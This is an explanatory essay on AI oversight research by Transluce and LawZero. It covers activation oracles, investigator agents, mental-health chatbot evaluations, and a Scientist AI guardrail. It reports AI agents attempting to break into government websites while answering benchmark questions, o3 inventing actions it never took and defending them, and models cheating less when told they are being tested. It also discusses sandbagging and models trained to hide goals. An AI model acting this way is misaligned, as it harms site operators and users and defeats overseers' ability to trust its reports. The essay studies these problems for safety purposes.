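All four tasks have answers that a program can check, so the researchers don't need people to explain the activations first. But the training covers only a few kinds of question. When someone asks whether a model is hiding a goal, the oracle has to apply what it learned from guessing users' characteristics and predicting text.

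Outside researchers have tried exactly this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studied models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Its main method was a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. The researchers wanted a second opinion that didn't depend on the probe, and Transluce gave them an oracle before its public release. They removed the model's written reasoning, asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and supplied the answer "Yes", which in these cases was a lie. The oracle then judged the model's truthfulness from its activations at that point. The score was

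P(No) / [P(Yes) + P(No)],

where each P is the probability that the oracle gives to an answer. If it gives "No" 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4, the score is 0.6. A higher score means that the oracle judges the model to be less truthful.

A yes-or-no question avoids vague answers and lets researchers compare many conversations, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. The oracle might recover enough of the conversation to recognise a suspicious situation and then guess, as any capable language model could.

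### Fluent but wrong answers

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of public oracles for Qwen3 models, not Transluce's, on tasks outside their training. The answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, which the researchers call text inversion, where the oracle recovers the words near an activation and paraphrases them.

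If a model writes "I checked the file" when it hasn't, an oracle might answer that the model is making a false claim about a file. That answer would look the same whether it came from information in the activations about what really happened, or from the words "checked the file" and the fact that people rarely ask an oracle about honest behaviour.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trained oracles on text the model itself had written, improved the question-and-answer data, used more layers and changed how the activations enter the oracle. They report that the oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They also released AObench, a set of tests for comparing oracles.

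Transluce's recipe already uses every layer. But more than a third of its training examples involve predicting the context of web text, and the earlier study attributes text inversion to this kind of training. This is a reason to test Transluce's oracles for text inversion, though it isn't evidence that they have the problem.

As a control, researchers can give the same question to a language model that sees the conversation but not the activations. If that model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's answers are no evidence about the internal state of the model being studied. Researchers can also use pairs of conversations with identical text in which only a hidden fact differs. SynthSys is close to this design because the decoder never sees the hint. Neither test is possible for a question such as "Does this model have a goal it would deny?" unless somebody already knows the answer, so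 researchers train models with known secrets and hope that natural ones work similarly.

Another check is to rebuild the activations from the explanation. Natural language autoencoders, the Anthropic tool that Neuronpedia now hosts, are trained this way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that this training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. Two models trained together could rebuild an activation from text that means something different to a human reader. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

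When an explanation names a cause, such as that a model refused because of legal liability, the most direct test is to change the activations. This test is harder to run for an oracle than for a concept decoder, because the oracle's answer doesn't identify which direction to suppress. Transluce's newer tools therefore produce explanations that are more convenient than Monitor's but harder to check.

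Steinhardt's plan for the next stage tries to solve this by having the system produce experiments along with its answers. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model to turn a question into a short computer program and find cases that satisfy the program. His example is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The program generates 20 tasks and gives them to the model with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation. Another model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If the average is 7.9 without the label and 6.0 with it, the gap of 1.9 exceeds the program's threshold of 1.5.

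A person can rerun the program and inspect the replies instead of trusting the system's description. Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'" because running a program produces its true output, but people can still misinterpret that output. The label might make the model more cautious or brief, and the rating model might mistake this for lower skill. With only 20 tasks, chance could also explain some of the gap. Someone still has to decide whether the program measures sandbagging, although that is easier to argue about than an oracle's unexplained answer.

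Under the plan, the system would first learn from a large collection of experiments based on published papers, then practise on tasks with checkable results, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language. Transluce has published its intermediate targets, so outsiders can check whether it meets them.

### What displays do for ordinary users

Transluce argues in its letter that the public should have a say in whether AI models are safe to release. If so, it matters whether people without technical training can use what these tools show. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a different display at the MIT Media Lab. Online participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and some saw a chart predicting its personality, including how flattering, toxic or empathetic it would be.

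The researchers computed the chart from the model's activations. For each trait, they took the average activations in replies that showed the trait and subtracted the average in replies that lacked it. This gave a direction, like the "currency" direction v. They then measured how strongly that direction was present at the end of the participant's instructions.

Participants who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more and liked the display, but they didn't revise their instructions any differently from those who hadn't seen it. Participants also misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues conclude that people need such tools, but they measured these mistakes against the activations, so where a person and the chart disagreed about how flattering a chatbot was, the chart could have been wrong.

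The increase in trust is therefore not clearly a benefit. It would be one if the chart were accurate and the chatbot deserved the trust. Otherwise, such a display could make people more confident in a bad chatbot without helping them improve it. A better study would give some participants a deliberately wrong chart and see whether they notice.

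## Transluce: finding harmful behaviour and reporting it in public

Transluce's tools for studying a model's internals need access to its activations, but anyone who can send a model prompts can study its replies. About half of the publications Transluce lists examine AI from the outside in this way, covering what chatbots tell users and what AI agents do on the internet. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites or running code.

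### Why random tests miss rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can pass a small test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If a model gives a harmful reply to one request in a million, a test of 1,000 random requests has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a billion requests would be expected to produce about 1,000 harmful replies.

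Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from a small test. They estimate the probability that each test request produces the behaviour, then use the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more requests. Developers can use the forecast to anticipate problems, but its accuracy depends on how well the test requests represent those of real users. Transluce instead trains AI systems to search for requests that produce the behaviour.

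### Investigator agents

An investigator agent is an AI model trained to find inputs that bring out a specified behaviour in another model. A person describes the behaviour in ordinary language, such as "the model encourages the user to harm themselves". Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent reads the description and writes a prompt.
2. The model under study replies.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores how well the reply fits the description.
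4. The training program adjusts the agent's weights so that it writes more prompts like those that scored well.

Investigator agents are trained with the score as their reward. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) describes Transluce's first version of these agents. They first learn to guess the prompt that led to a given reply, then improve by comparing their own attempts. Further training pushes them towards new strategies, because an agent that has found one successful prompt tends to keep writing it.

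The prompts also have to be realistic. Otherwise an agent could get a high score by asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence, which would reveal nothing about the risk to ordinary users.

### The propensity bound

An agent can learn only if some of its prompts score better than others. If the behaviour it is looking for appears once in 5,000 replies, nearly every prompt scores zero, and the agent can't tell a promising prompt from a useless one. Transluce addressed this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025) with the propensity bound (PRBO), which the summary on 3Blue1Brown describes as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's replies fit a plain-language description.

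Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and let R(y) be a rating from 0 to 1 of how fully y fits the description. The model's propensity to show the behaviour is

P(x) = Σ p(y|x) R(y),

added up over all possible replies. There are far too many replies to do this sum directly. A standard way round the problem is to use a helper, such as a copy of the model with instructions to show the behaviour. If the helper writes reply y with probability q(y), then

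log P(x) ≥ Σ q(y) [log p(y|x) + log R(y) − log q(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over the helper's replies, so a modest number of them is enough to estimate it. The researcher calculates how likely the original model was to write each reply, which is easy with an open-weight model, so she doesn't have to wait for that model to produce a harmful one. Subtracting log q(y) corrects for the helper being set up to produce harmful replies.

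Suppose only two possible replies are harmful, each with a probability of 0.0001 and a rating of 1. The true propensity is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The helper writes one of them 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is

log 0.0001 − (0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = −9.21 + 0.50 = −8.71,

which corresponds to a propensity of about 0.000165. This is a little below the true value, as a lower bound should be.

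If the agent rewrites the prompt and makes both harmful replies three times as likely, a tester who samples 100 ordinary replies will still see nothing harmful 94 percent of the time. But the bound triples to about 0.0005, so the agent gets credit for the improvement and can build on it. If the ratings are right, a poor helper makes the bound too low but can't make it too high, apart from sampling error.

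Transluce used the PRBO to train agents against the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found previously unreported behaviour, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. A user can therefore get such a reply without trying to provoke the model. The bound doesn't measure how many users will get one, because it applies to a prompt that the agent has already chosen. A 10 percent rate of harmful replies to that prompt matters much less if people almost never write anything like it.

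Transluce also used these agents in a demonstration audit of an open-weight model, looking for behaviour that policy experts had specified. In separate work, Transluce reports that small specialised models could get past the safeguards of every leading system it tested.

### WeirdChat

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) published the results of this kind of search in *WeirdChat*, a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour and over 175,000 annotated transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen3.6. They used one method that gradually changes a prompt to bring out a behaviour and another that generates and tests prompts in bulk.

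Some of the results are only odd. DeepSeek answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian, and Inkling, another of the models, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. Other results are dangerous, such as when one of the Qwen models told a seriously ill user that ending his life was the only way to relieve his family of the cost of his care. Later in the same reply, the model gave him a crisis line number and told him that his life had value.

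A search that rewards high scores will also find any transcripts that the judge scores highly by mistake. An early judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore gave the judge a series of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. People labelled transcripts from the search, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's answers consistently matched those labels.

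The judge, Gemma 4 31B, is also one of the six models in the catalogue. The human labels reduce the risk that it scored its own replies too leniently, but a second judge would have been a useful check.

After finding a pattern, the researchers sampled many more replies to the same prompts to measure how often it occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1 percent of replies and others in nearly all of them. As with the PRBO, these rates apply to prompts chosen because they cause problems. The catalogue also covers only replies to a single message, so it leaves out harm that develops over a long conversation.

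Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why the models behave in these ways. The published transcripts give other researchers the exact prompts, so they can investigate by changing parts of a prompt or looking inside the model. Companies that build products on these models can also see what problems their products might have.

### A model that invented its own actions

One category in WeirdChat covers models that misrepresent what they have done. Transluce had reported this problem in April 2025, after testing a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one conversation, o3 said that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer, which it had no way of doing.

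The researchers first noticed such claims in their own conversations with o3. They then had another AI system question o3 in many more conversations and searched the transcripts for similar cases. When a user challenged a claim about an invented action, o3 often defended it with more invented details.

Transluce describes the tendency as persistent, but its search was designed to provoke false claims, so it couldn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. OpenAI measured a related problem in its own tests with PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The o3 model made things up in response to 33 percent of the questions, compared with 16 percent for the earlier o1 and 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini.

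Transluce's researchers suggested that the training method was partly to blame. A model rewarded for correct final answers gains nothing by admitting that it can't do the necessary work, and it may learn to sound as though it has done it. Another possible cause is that o3 lost access to its earlier reasoning when the user sent a new message. If the user then asked how it had reached an answer, it might make up a plausible account. Both explanations are reasonable, but only OpenAI could test them properly, by changing how it trained or ran the model.

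OpenAI said o3 did worse on PersonQA because it makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. A spokesperson said that research on reducing such errors was ongoing. Making more claims gives a model more chances to be wrong, which may account for false facts about people, but it explains less well why o3 claimed to have used a laptop it never had.

### Docent and a hidden time limit

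Transcripts of AI agents are very hard to read through because a single task can produce many pages. Transluce's Docent software uses language models to search and summarise these transcripts, and users can ask it questions in ordinary language.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) is a good example. Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete complex tasks by typing commands into a computer. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9 percent and the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4 percent, so the newer model seemed to have got worse.

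Transluce reran the benchmark and found a larger gap, of 11.4 percentage points. The team then looked for tasks that one model completed and the other failed. For each failure, a language model compared the two records and wrote a short explanation. Docent combined more than 100 of these explanations to find differences that recurred across tasks.

The team found that GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49 percent of its runs, compared with 29 percent for GPT-5 Codex. The newer model tended to start long processes, such as training a model or installing large packages, and the benchmark stopped it before they finished. The benchmark's instructions didn't mention a time limit, so neither model could plan for it. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher.

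The investigation took less than an hour. It shows that the leaderboard was partly measuring whether a model happened to choose quick methods, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex is the better model. The tasks on which neither model ran out of time are probably shorter than average, so the newer model's advantage might not extend to longer ones. Rerunning the benchmark with the time limit stated in the instructions would show which model is better.

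The counting matters because a language model can write a convincing but wrong explanation of a failure. Docent lets users see and edit the script behind an analysis, and Transluce published its run records so that others could repeat the work.

Transluce says more than 25 organisations had used Docent by the end of 2025. They included the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines, the safety organisations METR, Redwood, Apollo and Palisade, and the investment firm Bridgewater. Government evaluators also used it, as did researchers at Princeton and the University of Illinois. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming agents, has built it into its system.

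### The mental health evaluation

Transluce's largest study of chatbots is about how they respond to people in a mental health crisis. The lab published it on August 31, 2026, while OpenAI and Google were facing lawsuits over users who had killed themselves after discussing suicide with chatbots.

Transluce couldn't ethically run such a test on people in crisis, so it used language models to play them. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many designed to be difficult cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, an average of about four between each user and each version. Because every model was tested with the same users, differences in the results are easier to attribute to the models.

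More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check the 14 behaviours that the evaluation scores. They came from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line. Seven of the behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping someone reach human support, have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the project, are less clear-cut. They include helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide. Automated judges scored the conversations, and people labelled some of them as a check.

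Simulated users may not talk like real ones, so OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, as Axios reported in *Study* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic.

The newest models did much better than earlier ones. They almost never endorsed suicide, and they directed people to human support much more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more often and rarely suggesting that users turn to other people.

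These percentages can't be applied directly to the public, since Transluce chose many of its users to be hard cases. Transluce also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with older models: by 2026 they were available only through the developer interface, not through the chatbot apps where most people had used them, and the apps may have had extra protections. With special access from the companies, Transluce compared the apps and the developer interface directly for current models and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This makes it less likely that missing protections explain the whole difference between old and new models.

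The remaining failures mostly occur when a user presents something dangerous as a practical task. A model may express concern and recommend a crisis line, then help write a farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to provide the harmful material with no warning, but a score based only on whether a model recommends a crisis line would not reflect the problem. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting distress in such requests.

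OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all responded that they were working on their safeguards, and OpenAI called the results encouraging. Transluce published the transcripts, the descriptions of its simulated users and the scoring rules, so other researchers can check whether they agree with the judges. It plans to release the evaluation software by the end of 2026 and may adapt it to eating disorders, manipulation and political persuasion.

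### AI agents on public and government websites

In September 2026, Transluce reported on harm that had happened outside simulations. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a security service that opens web pages on request and saves the results. They found tens of thousands of requests apparently made by AI agents to reach websites that the agents couldn't open directly.

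Most of the cases were attempts to look up obscure facts. On March 6, for example, an agent tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and turned to more elaborate workarounds each time a simpler method failed. In May and June, agents tried to break into three websites that publish data. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two more cases from the records of a Portuguese web archive.

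| Date in 2026 | Target | Evidence about the source |
|---|---|---|
| May 25–26 | University of New Mexico digital library | No direct link to a company |
| May 28 | Data USA | Linked to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own |
| May 28 and June 9 | Library and Archives Canada | Tactics like those of OpenAI's agents, but no confident attribution |
| June 17 | US Department of Education | More than 10,000 requests with a tag beginning "oai" |
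| June 20–21 | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Linked to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own |

All the attempts were simple, and none in the records appears to have succeeded. But the records are incomplete, so Cable and colleagues can't rule out successful attempts elsewhere. Agents also probed other US government sites, including those of the White House and the Department of Justice, in ways that fell short of hacking but sometimes broke the sites' rules.

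The Education Department case is the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do. They sent the site more than 200,000 requests, many of them for data on school counsellors and race-related bullying in particular southern states in the 2017–18 school year. These requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests whether models can find information on the web. Among the requests with the "oai" tag, 99.6 percent used combinations of values that fit the question. So it looks as if someone gave the agents a research question, and one or more of them attempted a hack while trying to answer it.

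The researchers had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning, so this is an inference. A tag is weak evidence of origin because anyone could add one. A person could have written a program that sent the same requests, but the match with a benchmark question and the variety of workarounds make agents the more likely explanation. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned these tactics over several rounds of training, because their methods became more sophisticated between November 2025 and June 2026, but they say the evidence doesn't prove this.

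On the day of the first report, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. His announcement probably covered the case Transluce had found. In the United States, the Education Department said it had seen no effect on its services. According to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*, Canada's cyber security centre knew of the activity and had no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

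OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had interacted in unusual ways with sites run by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as The Daily Beast reported in *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites*. OpenAI was still investigating the Education Department case. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation, and admitted it had not been as fast as it would have liked.

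Other companies' models have behaved in similar ways. In October, a volunteer's post on Transluce's site described MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get round registration and anti-bot checks during benchmark runs. The post doesn't establish that any of them succeeded.

These reports relied entirely on public records, which makes them a strong argument for having outsiders investigate AI. But outsiders could find these cases only because the agents happened to use services that publish their traffic, and OpenAI's logs would reveal far more.

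### Can developers train models to pass?

The objection from Goodhart's law applies to all this published material, because developers could train their models to pass the tests. For example, they could train on the simulated users and scoring rules from the mental health evaluation, which would improve their next results whether or not the models were safer. The experiment with Olmo 3 and reworded test questions shows this worry is realistic.

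However, training on a test is a problem only when the model improves on the published examples and nowhere else. If a developer uses Transluce's examples to teach a model not to encourage delusions, and the model behaves better with everyone, then publishing them has achieved its purpose.

An evaluator can check for this by keeping some examples private. Suppose a model reinforces delusions in 30 percent of conversations with simulated users, whether the users are published or private. After further training, the rate falls to 5 percent with the published users. If it falls to 8 percent with the private ones, nearly all the improvement is real. If it falls only to 25 percent, most of the improvement is specific to the published users. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows the lab to withhold some examples so that it can verify whether a developer has fixed a problem.

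Evaluators can also replace their tests. An investigator agent can search for new prompts each time a developer releases a model, and a developer can't train on prompts that don't exist yet. Software has made new tests much faster to write. Anthropic says it designed and generated tests of four behaviours in only a few days with Bloom, its tool for this, and it ran them on 16 models. A developer could still train against the same kind of agent, but it would then have to fix the model's behaviour across a wide range of prompts rather than just on a known list.

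Competing tests help too. Three weeks after Transluce published its evaluation, OpenAI released its own open benchmark, built with more than 80 mental health professionals (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). If OpenAI's models improved on its own benchmark but not on Transluce's, outsiders would have good reason to ask why.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, even when the test is secret or newly written. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The drop for Fable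 5.2 is large, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Anthropic has the same concern. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

Models may also behave differently depending on who is asking, which Transluce examined in *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (August 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026), reports that the study found Claude becomes less confident when it recognises the user as an alignment researcher, someone who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The people most likely to test Claude may therefore see different behaviour from what other users see. Researchers can check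 for this by asking the same questions under several names, including invented ones.

More realistic tests are harder to recognise as tests, which is another reason for Transluce to base its simulated users on real chats. It has published a privacy-protecting dataset about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, so other evaluators can do the same. Using real chats also makes evaluators more dependent on developers, because only developers hold the original conversations.

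The agent reports avoid the problem in a different way. The agents that probed government websites may well have been taking a test of finding facts, but nobody was scoring how they treated the websites. A developer can't train a model to look good in an investigation that nobody has planned yet, except by making it behave better in general. But such an investigation can begin only after the agents have acted.

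## LawZero: government money for an AI built to check other AIs

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, wants to build a different kind of model rather than look for faults in companies' existing ones, as Transluce does. Bengio, its co-president and scientific director, won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for research behind today's AI. The planned system, which he calls Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain its estimates, without having goals of its own. One of its main uses would be to judge the actions other AI systems propose and block those that are too risky.

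Bengio traces the danger to the way companies train models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, so it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Further training rewards it for results, such as answers that people like. The model may come to pursue goals that nobody gave it and that its answers don't reveal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit agency. Companies are investing heavily in agents because they expect agents to do valuable work, but Bengio argued in TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* that AI can speed up science without acting on its own.

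### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

LawZero's plan starts with the training data, in which each record must be either a fact or a communication act, which states that someone said something and gives the source and date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The paper gives the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that falsely says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true.

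The model then has to explain why people said these things. Whenever someone claims X, "X is true" must be among the explanations it considers. Suppose the model gives a 10 percent probability that a bridge has closed, and then a newspaper reports the closure. If the newspaper would print this report 80 percent of the time when the bridge is closed and 2 percent of the time when it is open, the new probability is

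(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.82.

If a careless newspaper would print it 40 percent of the time when the bridge is open, the probability rises only to 0.18. The model can therefore learn from unreliable text without treating it as true or copying it.

This calculation is Bayes' rule. LawZero wants the model to approximate it for all of its data at once. The target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

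where P₀ is the probability before seeing any data, Dₙ is the dataset, and y is the statement in question, given x. A model is honest in the paper's sense if it reports its best estimate of this probability whatever effect the answer might have. It can still be wrong. Because the exact calculation is far too large, a second component, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant statements. The model estimates their probabilities and averages over them, and users can read the statements as an explanation.

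Outside mathematics and science, most text consists of claims, so the model will see few confirmed facts about subjects such as politics. It might learn to treat "X is true" as "most people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the difference because one fact can explain many separate claims, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. They also set out requirements for labelling the data but do not give a finished method.

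### Consequence invariance

A prediction can change what happens. If a model forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a developer rewarded the model when its published forecasts came true, the model could learn to cause the events it predicts.

LawZero addresses this with consequence invariance, a rule that training must never reward or select a model because of the effects of its answers. The model learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after release. The model can still predict the effects of its own answers, and researchers who later observe those effects can add them to the dataset for the next model.

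The formal definition uses a relabelling σ of possible futures that changes neither the past nor any of the original probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such relabelling and every question it can answer. If it favours one of two futures that were equally likely to begin with, it breaks this rule.

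In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the model's forecast influences the direction. The relabelling swaps up and down. If the model gives a 60 percent chance of a step up from −3, it must give a 60 percent chance of a step down from 3. So it can't steer the number towards 5 from both −3 and 3, because that would require pushing up each time. It could still steer towards 0, so the definition excludes many hidden targets but not all.

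A partly trained model will almost certainly break the rule by making uneven errors, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a model and its relabelled counterpart in the same way. They have not yet worked out exactly how this formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### A guardrail decision

The guardrail is separate code that uses the model's predictions. It asks for the probability of a specified harm if an action goes ahead, p₁, and if it doesn't, p₀. It then calculates

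Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

A negative Δ counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the guardrail blocks the action. Unlike the model's training, the guardrail is meant to respond to consequences, but it follows a rule that people can read.

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's computers wants to delete old backups. The harm is a permanent loss of customer data. The model puts the risk at 0.1 percent if the agent does nothing and 0.3 percent if it deletes the files. With natural logarithms,

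Δ = −5.81 − (−6.91) = 1.10.

If α is 0.5, the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the agent instead proposes moving the files to another disk, which raises the risk to 0.12 percent, Δ is 0.18 and the guardrail allows the move.

This rule depends on relative changes in risk. With the same threshold, it would block an action that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million, but allow one that raises a risk from 20 to 25 percent. A designer who wants to prevent as many accidents as possible would need a second limit on the absolute increase.

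Small risks can also add up. Ten actions with a Δ of 0.4 would each pass, but if their effects on the log-odds add, together they would raise a 0.1 percent risk to about 5 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest sharing a fixed risk budget among the actions but leave the details to future work. They also assume that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which would be wrong for an agent halfway through landing a plane. They acknowledge that cases where inaction is risky need separate analysis.

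### The main theorem

The guardrail relies on the model's estimates, so a model with a hidden goal could defeat it by underrating the harm of certain actions. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous model. A model is dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem states that

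P(training produces a dangerous model) ≤ C × R.

To define R, the researchers sort all possible models into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any band before training. Training can multiply the dangerous share within a band by at most C. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous model is at most one in a billion. If C is also a trillion, the upper limit on that chance is 1, so the theorem provides no reassurance.

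The proof takes only a few lines. In every band, the share of dangerous models after training is at most C × R, so the same is true across all the bands. The theorem requires that C hold for every band and training step, and that training not produce models that had no chance of occurring at the start. Showing that C and R are small is the difficult part.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a Scientist AI monitoring a mental health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 percent of models would make any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

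0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The number is so small only because the example assumes independence. The theorem doesn't, and the researchers call the number illustrative. A model that hasn't learned that flattery can reinforce a delusion might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1 percent of models had this gap, 1 percent would be dangerous. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors line up with common ways in which models differ.

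The argument about C is more convincing. Consequence-invariant training gives no signal about which errors would serve a harmful plan, so it has no direct way to favour them, which removes an obvious incentive for deception. Training could still favour dangerous models by accident, for example if a shortcut that improves most predictions also makes the model underrate one kind of harm.

### What the theorem leaves open

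Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous models with similar training losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian predictions, which depend on the available data. If the data contains no sign of a new kind of attack, even a perfect Scientist AI might approve it. The researchers must separately assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictions were ideal. People must also decide which harms to specify. A model might contain information that it can't express in words, and the Explainer wouldn't show it.

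In its summary of the paper, LawZero (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

The paper reports no experiments with a Scientist AI. It proposes asking a model pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a claim or a fact, and checking whether its answers stay the same when a question is rephrased or translated. Researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model with the new method and compare its safety and reasoning with the original's. This early test would need relatively few resources, although the paper says a real Scientist AI should not start from such a model. In separate experiments that don't test LawZero's design, Bengio and several co-authors found that existing models can recognise artificial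 noise in their own activations.

### Acting and keeping up

One objection is that a predictor becomes part of an agent once somebody uses it to act. A program could ask Scientist AI which of 1,000 business plans would make the most money, carry out the best one and repeat the process. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system could be an agent. They reply that people could inspect its goals in the code, and that the predictor would still be trained without rewards for consequences.

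A readable goal is an advantage, but it doesn't make the chosen plan safe. A program that looks for the most profitable plan the guardrail will allow is also likely to find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a program that tries 1,000 harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. This can happen even if the predictor is completely honest. The theorem doesn't cover such systems, yet LawZero says its current research is moving toward agentic extensions.

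Another objection is that Scientist AI may fall behind the systems it is supposed to check. Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, as quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. At the launch, he planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems.

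According to the paper, the labelled data contains all the information in the original text, so a Scientist AI could in principle predict text as well as an ordinary language model using the same amount of computing. Nobody has shown this in practice. Companies also make their models more capable by rewarding them for completing tasks, and LawZero rules out such rewards when they teach a model to prefer particular outcomes in the world. Recognising a dangerous plan may be easier than inventing one, which would help the guardrail, but a capable agent could disguise an attack as routine maintenance.

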